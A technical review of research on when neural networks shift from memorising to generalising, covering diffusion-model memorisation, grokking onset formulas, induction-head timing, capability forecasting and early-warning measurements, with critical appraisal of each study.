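As the training set grew, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised ones rose. Spurious images peaked around the boundary between memorisation and generalisation. The change happens over a range of dataset sizes, because a single model can produce several kinds of image. For example, a model trained on 7,310 images of objects and animals generated both copies and new pictures.

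Pham and colleagues had predicted the spurious images from the theory of associative memory, in which a network stores each memory as the bottom of a valley and recalls it by moving downhill. An ideal denoiser that knows only its training images has the same kind of landscape. Suppose there are two training images a distance d apart, and the noise at some step has standard deviation s. Each image has its own valley if

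d > 2s.

If the images are closer than that, the valleys merge into one, with its lowest point halfway between them. The model can then be drawn to an image that was not in its training data. When Pham and colleagues trained models on points from a circle, two points gave only copies, nine gave the first new valleys, and a thousand let the model generate points all the way round. The theory predicted that spurious images would appear between copying and creating, but not the dataset size at which they would appear. The counts also depend on cut-off distances that the researchers chose from the data.

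In the last steps of generation there is hardly any noise left, so every training image again has its own valley in this landscape. An ideal denoiser would therefore always end up copying a training image, even with a large training set, but trained diffusion models often don't.

### How much each pixel can see

In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) explain this with a mathematical model in which the denoiser estimates each pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a small patch around it. The denoiser calculates how likely each training image is to have produced that patch, then averages the corresponding pixel across all the training images, weighted by those probabilities. If one image gets nearly all the probability, the denoiser copies the pixel from that image. If many images share the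 probability, it combines their pixels, and different pixels in the output can draw on different training images.

With |D| training images, singling one out takes log|D| nats of information. If the patch provides I nats, the remaining uncertainty is

S = log|D| − I,

or zero if I is larger than log|D|. The model memorises when S is zero and generalises when it is positive. With 50,000 images, log|D| is 10.8. A patch that provides 8 nats leaves 2.8, which is like choosing between about 17 equally likely images. A patch that provides 12 nats identifies a single image, and preventing this would take more than 160,000 images. Data requirements therefore grow exponentially with the information in the patch, so a small reduction in what each pixel sees can replace a large increase in data.

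Hunt and colleagues derived this boundary without fitting any constants to the transition. In the limit of a very large dataset and patches with many dimensions, S reaches zero at an exact point, where its curve has a kink but no jump. With fewer dimensions, the boundary blurs. They tested the formula with patches of 5 by 5 pixels. On artificial data, for which they could calculate the information, the measured uncertainty closely followed the prediction. On photographs of faces and everyday objects, they had only an upper bound on the information, so those results agree with the formula but don't test the boundary's exact position.

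A model can avoid copying its training images and still produce poor ones. In one test, 5-pixel patches avoided memorisation but removed noise poorly, because each pixel was estimated from too little of the picture. Fifteen-pixel patches restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one. The best results came at 7 pixels, close to the size at which memorisation begins. The largest patch that avoids memorisation grows in proportion to the amount of noise and to the square root of log|D|, where |D| is the number of training images, so going from a thousand images to a million makes it only about 40% wider.

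The theory leaves out network architecture and the course of training, so it applies to trained networks only as far as they behave like the mathematical model. They do behave like it early in training. When Hunt and colleagues gave the same noise to their model and to two common kinds of diffusion network, the resulting images were very similar. Networks trained on separate sets of images also produced nearly the same pictures as each other. The networks matched the mathematical model most closely after 10 to 30 epochs, then slowly diverged from it.

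Hunt and colleagues cite several studies, including *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* by Bonnaire and colleagues, for the idea that early training itself limits memorisation. On that view, a diffusion model can generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of the order in grokking. A training set large enough to prevent copying in a short run might then be too small for a longer one.

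## Can the onset be predicted before training starts?

A network with enough data to generalise may do so after a few hundred training steps or after a hundred thousand. Researchers have tried to predict when this will happen from the settings of a run, mostly for very small networks. They have also tried to use the behaviour of smaller language models to predict which abilities a larger one will have.

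### A formula fitted to 384 settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers and no attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 runs covered every combination of three widths, four training set sizes, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, with a limit of 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 generalised. For those 297, Kataria fitted the formula

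T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64),

where T is the first step at which test accuracy exceeds 95%. The last column below shows how much earlier the formula puts the onset at the top of each range than at the bottom.

| Symbol | Setting | Range tested | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Width of the network's layers | 128 to 512 | 1.5 times |
| D | Share of all pairs used for training | 0.3 to 0.97 | 11 times |
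| η | Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 5.5 times |
| λ | Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 9 times |

Raising the data share from 0.3 to 0.5 divides T by (0.5/0.3)^2.04, or about 2.8, so a network that would have generalised at step 10,000 should do so at about step 3,500. Raising weight decay from 0.3 to 1.0 divides T by about 2.2, which would move the onset from step 10,000 to about step 4,600.

Kataria concludes that data matters much more than the size of the network. The exponents support this if we compare the effects of doubling each setting, but a data share of 0.6 can't be doubled because a share can't exceed 1. Over the ranges tested, weight decay mattered almost as much as data. The exponent for width is the least certain because it is based on only three widths. It falls from 0.27 to 0.19 if the onset is defined as 99% test accuracy instead of 95%.

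Kataria's paper is listed on the 2026 website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but the site doesn't show whether it was part of the main programme or a workshop. In a second ICML listing, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria describes the same runs and claims that the formula removes the need for pilot runs. That could be true only for someone training similar networks on similar tasks, because the 384 runs have already served as their pilot.

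### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.73). Extending it to let the settings interact raises this to 82%. In a harder test, Kataria left out every run at one level of a setting, such as the lowest learning rate, and predicted those runs from the rest. Depending on the setting, the extended formula's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and a tenth of them were off by more than a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. If it predicts step 10,000, the onset could easily come at step 6,500 or 15,000. That is accurate enough for choosing a training budget, but not for deciding when to watch for the change.

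Kataria ran most settings with only one seed, but repeated ten of them with five seeds each. The standard deviation of T across seeds was typically about 8% of its mean, which is small compared with the formula's errors, so variation between seeds probably had little effect on the exponents. The text gives 18% as the largest spread, but the table includes one of 68%, for a setting where one of the five seeds never generalised, so the choice of seed can determine whether a run generalises.

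The formula is also likely to fail for smaller datasets. A power law has no critical dataset size, so it predicts that a network trained on 10% of the addition table will generalise about nine times later than one trained on 30%. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, 10% would probably have been too little for a network trained from scratch to generalise at all. Near the critical size, the onset also changes much faster than the formula predicts. With about 30% of the data, the formula predicts that removing one percentage point delays the onset by about 7%, but Power and colleagues measured a delay of 40 to 50% on their permutation task.

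"Data" here means the share of the table, not the number of examples. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 31, with training sets enlarged either by adding more copies of the arithmetic to learn or by giving each number several names. The delay differed by no more than about a third from the value expected for a single table, whereas a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.

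### A boundary that may only be a deadline

Kataria also conjectures that below a critical weight decay of about 1.0, memorisation is stable and generalisation is suppressed however long training lasts. Nearly all runs at or above 1.0 generalised, but so did just under 60% of runs at 0.1, the lowest strength, which should not have happened if memorisation were stable there. In one setting with a weight decay of 0.1, all five seeds generalised, at around step 13,000 on average, less than a tenth of the allowed training time.

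Some of the networks that failed to generalise may only have needed more training. By Kataria's own formula, lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the onset 4.4 times later. A network that needed 40,000 steps at 1.0 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, and the experiment would record it as never generalising.

The same time limit may have distorted the exponent for weight decay. Kataria fitted the formula only to runs that generalised, which leaves out the slowest ones, and these were concentrated at low weight decay. T also includes the time taken to memorise the training data. Both choices make the effect of weight decay look weaker. Work that measures only the delay after memorisation finds a stronger effect. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, with 12 seeds per setting, the exponent was −1.02, very close to the inverse proportion that Liu and colleagues had found.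 (Kataria did fit a second model that included the unfinished runs, but reports only that its effects had the same signs.)

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) provides a much finer map, covering 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for a small network learning addition modulo 23. The map has four regions: one where the network memorises without generalising, one where it also generalises, one where it fits the training data and then loses the fit, and one where it never fits the data. More weight decay is therefore not always better. The example that generalised had a weight decay of about 0.0001, thousands of times lower than Kataria's proposed boundary, because the loss, optimiser and learning rate were different. A critical value for one set-up, if one exists, therefore can't be applied to another without new experiments.

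### Predicting the delay from the weight norm

If the delay is the time that weight decay takes to shrink the weights, as in Omnigrok, it should be inversely proportional to the learning rate as well as to weight decay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, report both relationships across 293 runs. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, then turned the idea into a numerical formula:

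delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ).

V is the square of the weight norm. V_mem is its value when the network has just memorised the training data, and V* is its value when the network generalises. The constant κ corrects for the optimiser, AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. κ would be 1 if weight decay acted alone, but it was about 0.24 in one-layer transformers, so the norm shrank at about a quarter of the rate expected from weight decay alone. Adam's updates remain fairly large even when the gradients are small, which counteracts some of the shrinkage.

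This correction could explain much of why Omnigrok's simple formula underestimates the delay. For Nanda and colleagues' network, it raises the estimated time for the weights to shrink tenfold from about 2,300 steps to about 9,600. The observed delay was about 8,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues took κ and V* from one setting and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The delays varied 41-fold, and the average error was 17.7%, close to the variation of about 20% between seeds. Across 46 runs that also included other tasks, the error was 23.3%. The method does much better than Kataria's formula, but it uses more information, including the weight norm at the end of memorisation, so it can forecast the delay only after training has begun. The method's constant also has to be measured for each architecture, and ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across the four tested.

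To test whether the norm causes the delay, which a correct forecast doesn't show, Truong and colleagues froze the norm or switched off weight decay immediately after memorisation. None of the six altered runs generalised, while all three unaltered ones did.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that this was probably a delay, not a permanent failure. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59 and recorded its weight norm when it generalised. In new runs, they rescaled all the weights after every step, starting after memorisation, to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. These are the median onsets over 16 seeds at the lowest learning rate:

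| Norm, relative to its value at onset in an ordinary run | Onset (step) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks generalised at every norm level, so no particular norm is required. The onset step grows roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, so raising ρ by 0.15 makes the onset about three times later. Above a ρ of about 1.25, the onset step grows more slowly. No run held at 1.30 generalised before step 20,000. In earlier runs limited to 20,000 steps, the researchers had wrongly concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation, and Kataria's conjecture may rest on the same mistake.

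In the experiment, the norm's effect on the onset is also too large to be explained by the size of each update relative to the weights. Between the lowest and highest norms in the table, that ratio changes by a factor of about 1.5, while the onset changes by a factor of 19. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm changed the onset by at most a factor of about three.

The rule has a narrow scope. It held with nearly the same exponent for moduli from 41 to 71, but the exponent was about twice as large in an attention network without layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. When the researchers added it, keeping the norm of any one part of the network high at most doubled the time to generalisation. Large language models normally include this or a similar operation. The norm of Prieto and colleagues' network rose as it grokked,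 which is another reason not to treat the norm as the general cause. The rule is also of little use for forecasting the onset, because finding its reference norm requires training an ordinary network until it generalises.

### When induction heads form

In language models, the timing of at least one event, the emergence of induction heads, can be estimated from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and also examined public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They tracked how strongly the best attention head in each model attended to the token it needed to copy. They then fitted connected straight lines to this score and took the first bend as the onset.

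The number of training tokens at onset was approximately

N = 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the batch size, or the number of passages processed in each weight update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Larger batches therefore bring the onset forward in updates, but by too little to save data.

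The formula omits model size because it had no significant effect. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and for each of six combinations of batch size and passage length, the onset was similar across three seeds. The predictions could still have sizeable errors despite this high correlation, because the settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. For the Pythia models, which trained on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives an onset of about 820 million tokens. Howe found almost no sign of induction heads in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens, so the onset came at least 30% later than predicted.

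The formula also doesn't hold for every copying task. In Lv and colleagues' harder copying test, halving or doubling the batch size hardly changed the number of updates before onset.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues created artificial text from real word-pair statistics and varied two quantities. Frequency is how often a token that appeared earlier in a passage appears again. Reliability is how often the same token follows it the second time. If "Dr" keeps recurring but a different name follows it each time, frequency is high and reliability is low.

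In 60 models, one for each combination, reliability mattered more. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For the heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.37 if a tenth of tokens are repeats and about 0.20 if half are. These figures are approximate, since they mark where the fitted head score reaches half its maximum, and some models formed heads slightly below the boundary. In further experiments with fully synthetic text, even very frequent and reliable repetition did not produce the heads, by the main measure, unless the next token ordinarily depended on the current one. The boundary predicts only whether the heads form, and the researchers did not combine it with the formula for when they form.

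### An onset derived from the data

The formulas so far come from fitting curves to finished runs. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) instead tried to derive an onset from the structure of the training data. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. An entity such as "lawyer" could be combined only with properties of its own class. The training text contained only some of the valid combinations, so the model had to infer the rest.

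The model trained on fresh sentences at every step. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps, and at around step 1,000 it suddenly learned which verbs could connect which entities. Its accuracy on descriptive properties, such as "tall", stayed low until around step 10,000 and then rose steadily. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorising combinations from the training text could have given a score of 15 to 20% at that point. The model later reached 30 to 35%, which they take as evidence that it was inferring combinations it had not seen.

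Their explanation treats the data as a network of links between entities and properties, with one link for each pair that has appeared together. Suppose the training data includes the statements that a man can be tall, that a man can walk and that a lawyer can be tall. The links from "lawyer" to "tall" to "man" to "walk" support the inference that a lawyer can walk. With few links, the network has only small, separate clusters and supports few such inferences. As links are added, a large connected cluster appears at a definite point. Physicists call this percolation, after the flow of liquid through a porous material.

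The threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose a class has E entities and K properties, and each possible link is present with probability p. Each entity then has about pK links to properties, and each property has about pE links to entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to their other entities therefore reaches about p²EK entities. The cluster keeps growing if this number is above 1, so the threshold is

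p = 1/√(EK).

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties in a class, p is about 0.25%, or 402 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Doubling the number of properties would raise the required number of pairs by 41%. When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties, the onset did come later, but the change did not affect the learning of grammar and verbs.

The theory explains how the onset shifts more convincingly than when it occurs. If a model could score about 15% at step 10,000 by remembering what it had read, it must already have seen far more than 0.25% of the pairs. The large cluster would then have formed long before accuracy began to rise, unless a pair counts as a link only after many repetitions. Predicting the training step would require knowing how quickly the model learns a link and, for ordinary text, what the entities and classes are. As with Du and colleagues'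 loss threshold, the onset is a definite point but need not be a jump, because the largest cluster grows continuously from there.

### From small models to large ones

The model size at which an ability appears is hardest to predict when every existing model still performs at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got more information from small models by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in their prompt. More fine-tuning examples raise that loss further, so even weaker models can do the task.

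The method works backwards from this. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, D, and estimated the pretraining loss at which performance began to improve for each number. They described the relationship by

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at onset, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models that have not been fine-tuned.

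They tested it on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models from 2023. They made predictions from the version with 3 billion parameters, which was at or close to chance on all four tasks, and checked them against those with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the larger models began to improve. Snell and colleagues then removed the most capable of the small checkpoints, to see how early they could have made a successful prediction:

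| Task | Training compute needed for the onset, relative to the models used for prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, a prediction from intermediate checkpoints failed, although predictions from both weaker and stronger ones succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that the lead is far smaller than the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for tasks where smaller models already scored above chance.

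An error of 0.1 nats may also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate trial with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve difficult programming problems would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against. At that conversion rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. The difference would be smaller for the weaker OpenLLaMA models, where the loss falls faster with size, but a fourfold lead still leaves little room for such an error.

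Fine-tuning still seems a better basis for prediction than waiting for ordinary scores to improve. It can also help developers compare training data. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They don't know why fine-tuning shifts the onset, and they warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

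### How often extrapolation fails

Once scores have risen above chance, researchers can try to predict those of larger models from the pretraining losses of smaller ones. The rules they use are called downstream scaling laws, because they concern what a model can do after pretraining. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that in only 39% of cases did scores closely follow a straight line after a suitable transformation. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely.

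Some of the other 61% might still have been predictable, since they might follow a curve. But a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the larger models, and the simplest choice succeeded only 39% of the time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or many models that already score above chance. A developer testing a new architecture may not have either.

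Predictions are more reliable when less changes between the small models and the large one. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokeniser, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. However, developers often change the data between generations. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites recent evidence that further training after pretraining produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. A forecast for the pretrained model may therefore be a poor guide to the version that the public will use.

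More flexible methods can reduce the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But a low average error is weak evidence that a method can predict an onset. Suppose a score stays at 25% for 19 checkpoints and jumps to 65% at the twentieth. A method that always predicts 25% would miss the jump but have an average error of only 2 points.

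## Which internal measurements change before test performance does?

Truong and colleagues' forecast of the delay relies on the weight norm, which is measured during training. Other researchers have looked for quantities that change while test accuracy is still flat. Restricted and excluded loss did so in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, but calculating them requires knowing which circuit the finished network uses. A practical warning needs a quantity that researchers can calculate before test accuracy rises.

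Ideally, the measurement would need only training data. Anyone with labelled held-out examples can test the network directly, so a measurement that uses them is useful only if it adds information that the test loss doesn't provide. A lead time, the number of training steps between a warning and the event it warns of, can also mislead, because most studies define the event as test accuracy reaching 95% or 98%. If accuracy takes 3,000 steps to climb from 1% to 95%, a warning 1,000 steps before it reaches 95% comes 2,000 steps after test performance started to improve.

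### Oscillations in the early training loss

The training loss is the candidate that takes the least computation to measure. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects. They noticed that the loss oscillated in networks that went on to generalise. To measure the oscillations, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of training loss and added up the squares of what remained. They call this sum the spectral energy, because it equals the total strength of the oscillations at all frequencies.

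They did this for a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths and compared the results with accuracy on held-out pairs after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar at several training set sizes. If the resemblance is reliable, a researcher could decide after 4% of a run whether to continue it.

The evidence is a visual match between maps, without an error rate. The learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so these two settings alone might predict the outcome just as well. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed would show whether the oscillations add any predictive information. High learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without directly producing generalisation, so the relationship isn't simple. Notsawo and colleagues count every network that generalises as grokking, with or without a delay, so the measurement is used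 to predict whether a network will generalise within 10,000 steps, not when.

Another early signal is synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but no single neuron carries. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports that early peaks in synergy can predict whether fully connected networks will grok on modular arithmetic.

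### Curvature across the direction of travel

Notsawo and colleagues also found that two directions accounted for over 98% of the variation in the weights during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, reports a similar pattern in transformers learning six operations modulo 97, where a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation in the attention weights. Xu describes the weights as moving along a narrow path and measures how strongly the loss surface curves to either side of it.

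The measure, called the commutator defect, tests whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, one takes a small step on training batch A and then another on batch B. One then goes back to the start and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the two end points are θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point and η is the step size. On a surface with the same slope everywhere, the order makes no difference and D is zero. On a curved surface, the first step usually changes the gradient for the second, so the end points differ. The calculation needs only training batches and takes four forward and backward passes. Xu repeats it for five pairs of batches every 100 to 500 steps, and counts a warning when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

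A rise in D doesn't have to come from curvature. For small steps,

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on each batch. Each term on top contains one gradient, but the bottom multiplies two. If the gradients shrank tenfold while the curvature stayed the same, D would rise tenfold. Gradients usually do shrink once a network has fitted its training data, although the curvature may shrink as well.

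In modular arithmetic, Xu found that the defect was 10 to 1,000 times higher in networks that grokked than in those that didn't. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports a lead time of 600 to 1,600 steps in those experiments and extends the method to two other tasks. In one, SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, it is given a string of 24 brackets and outputs how many are still open at each position. The SCAN network had about 1.5 million parameters and trained on 2,048 examples, while the bracket network had about 150,000 parameters and trained on 50 strings.

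On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The defect gave a warning 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of those runs, and no warning in the twelfth. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the defect gave a warning 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking in all 15.

The longest lead times come from networks that took very long to generalise. On SCAN, every warning came within the first 3,000 steps, whether the network generalised at step 1,700 or step 115,000. The warning is therefore a poor guide to when a network will generalise. For example, two seeds with the same learning rate both showed the warning at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

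Xu fits a power law to the SCAN results, in which the lead time grows as the onset step to the power 1.18, and argues that an exponent above 1 means warnings come proportionally earlier in slow runs. But a warning that always came at the same step would also give an exponent above 1. If it came at step 1,000, the lead time would be 1,000 steps for an onset at step 2,000 and 99,000 for an onset at step 100,000, which gives an exponent of 1.17. The fitted formula also fails for the slowest run, which had its onset at step 115,000. It gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training started.

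The lead time also depends heavily on how one defines the onset. Xu mostly uses the point where test accuracy reaches 98% in three consecutive tests, but one analysis uses the first time it reaches 95%. These are the results for three seeds on the bracket task at a learning rate of 0.001:

| Seed | Warning (step) | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 98% three times in a row |
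|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

With the 95% definition, the average lead time falls from about 4,700 steps to 800. Even 800 steps may overstate how long before test performance the defect changed, because accuracy must have started to rise before it reached 95%. In modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. A warning requires only a tenfold rise, so false alarms are a serious possibility.

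The narrow path itself is a less reliable signal. In one run on the bracket task, the share of weight variation in the leading direction peaked at step 600 and fell well before the network generalised, but on SCAN it kept rising throughout the transition.

### Interfering with the curvature

Xu also tested whether the curvature helps to cause grokking. For each task, an ordinary run established the main directions in which the weights moved. New runs then started from the same initial weights, with one of four interventions:

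| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push in a direction that increases the defect | No effect | Did not grok | About 50% sooner |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | Sooner | About 40% sooner |
| Removing the part of the gradient outside the main directions | Did not grok | Later | About 50% later |
| Penalising that part of the gradient | Did not grok | Did not grok | Later |

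Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking, while extra curvature helps only on some tasks. The experiments show that restricting this movement slows generalisation or prevents it within the allowed time. But confining a network to a few directions would probably interfere with many kinds of learning, whatever the curvature. A better control would remove a random part of the gradient of equal size.

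The speed-up on SCAN is also uncertain. Xu describes the run with added noise as 32% faster than the fastest ordinary seed, but it grokked at about step 8,500 and the fastest ordinary seed at about step 9,500, a difference of 11%. In the main SCAN experiment, ordinary networks with the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the run with added noise.

### How clearly the answers separate

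When a network generalises on addition modulo 97, we would expect it to represent 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 similarly, because both equal 7. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures this in the second-to-last layer of small transformers. Held-out examples with the same correct answer form a class, and the average of their representations is the class centre. The measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

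ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own centre).

The ratio is low when examples with the same answer are scattered and high when they form tight, well-separated groups. Golwala records it every 100 steps and counts a warning when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The onset is the first recorded step with test accuracy above 95%.

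For multiplication modulo 97, with 30% of the pairs as training data, the warning preceded the onset on all eight seeds, by 950 steps on average. The onset came between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The weight norm fell to 75% of its value at step 3,000 about 450 steps after the onset, too late to serve as a warning. This doesn't contradict Truong and colleagues, who calculated the delay from the norm rather than waiting for it to fall by a fixed amount. Lead times were longer in single runs on harder tasks, at 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for permutations, where the network generalised at step 20,200. In the permutation run, the weight norm also gave a warning, 12,600 steps ahead.

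With more training data, the advantage disappeared:

| Share of pairs used for training | Onset (step) | ILDR lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala attributes this to the representations and test accuracy changing together when data is plentiful. The definition of a warning could produce the same result, because the baseline is taken at step 3,000. If the onset comes at about that step, the baseline already includes the change it is used to detect. Choosing a suitable baseline therefore requires knowing roughly when the network will generalise.

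Another experiment tested whether one could stop training 200 steps after the warning. Across five seeds, test accuracy at that point was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, whereas guessing would score about 1%. Test performance was therefore already improving in every run, and the rise itself may make up much of the lead time. The most important comparison for ILDR would be with the test loss, which needs the same labelled held-out examples and takes less compute, but Golwala compares ILDR only with measurements of the weights and gradients. One ILDR measurement took the same time as 25 to 41 training steps.

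Golwala also changed the training settings at the moment of the warning. Cutting weight decay tenfold delayed the average onset from about step 5,600 to step 16,300, and cutting the learning rate tenfold prevented two of three networks from generalising by step 20,000. Raising either setting brought the onset forward by several hundred steps. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. However, weight decay and the learning rate affect the delay anyway, so making the same changes at a fixed step might have had a similar effect.

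### Spectral measures

Other measurements use the spectrum of a matrix, its set of eigenvalues, which indicate how strongly it acts in different directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) applies this to the covariance matrix of a network's representations, which describes how they vary across inputs. If p_i is the share of the variation in direction i and there are d directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

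H̃ = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log d.

It is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies in only one. With 128 directions, an even spread over ten gives 0.47.

In the proposed sequence, the weights first grow, and the entropy then falls below a critical value shortly before the network generalises. Growth in the weights alone does not trigger generalisation. Measuring the entropy requires inputs but no labels, and adds less than 1% overhead to a training step in standard set-ups. But the critical value differs between tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that one value holds across architectures. Anyone using the entropy as a warning on a new task would first have to find that task's critical value, presumably by training some networks until they grok.

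In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer borrow an idea from the study of chemical reactions in quantum chemistry. They track the eigenvalues of what they call a 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, and propose this matrix as a unified, computationally efficient way to observe phase transitions during training.

Some spectral measures only locate a transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tracks the distribution of a chosen quantity during training and derives a signal that rises around the transition in transformers learning modular addition. As a control, sorting the same runs by weight norm gave the opposite order, so the signal isn't just another measure of the norm.

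Spectral changes can also come too late to predict generalisation. In Xu's networks trained on SCAN and bracket tasks, the strongest component of the attention weights separated clearly from the next only after the networks had generalised, and the gap kept growing for thousands of steps. In modular arithmetic, the same separation had come before grokking.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) measures how far disturbances in the gradients spread as networks get larger. The fitted exponent rises from 0.90 before the transition to 1.20 afterwards. Estimating this exponent requires networks of several sizes (eight in the main experiment), so it can't provide a warning from a single run. The main experiment also used the same four examples for training and testing, so it studied a sudden change in learning without delayed generalisation.

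### Compression and the local learning coefficient

If generalisation replaces many memorised answers with a simpler rule, the network should become easier to compress. The complexity of a set of weights can be defined as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nobody can calculate this in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the weights as far as possible without raising the loss too much, then compresses the result. In its experiments, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised.

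The estimated LLC, a volume-based measure of a solution's complexity, rose and fell in a similar way in the networks Cullen and colleagues trained on addition. In both cases, the measure falls as test performance improves. A peak is also hard to use as a warning, because one can recognise it only after the curve has turned down, and a noisy curve may turn down several times.

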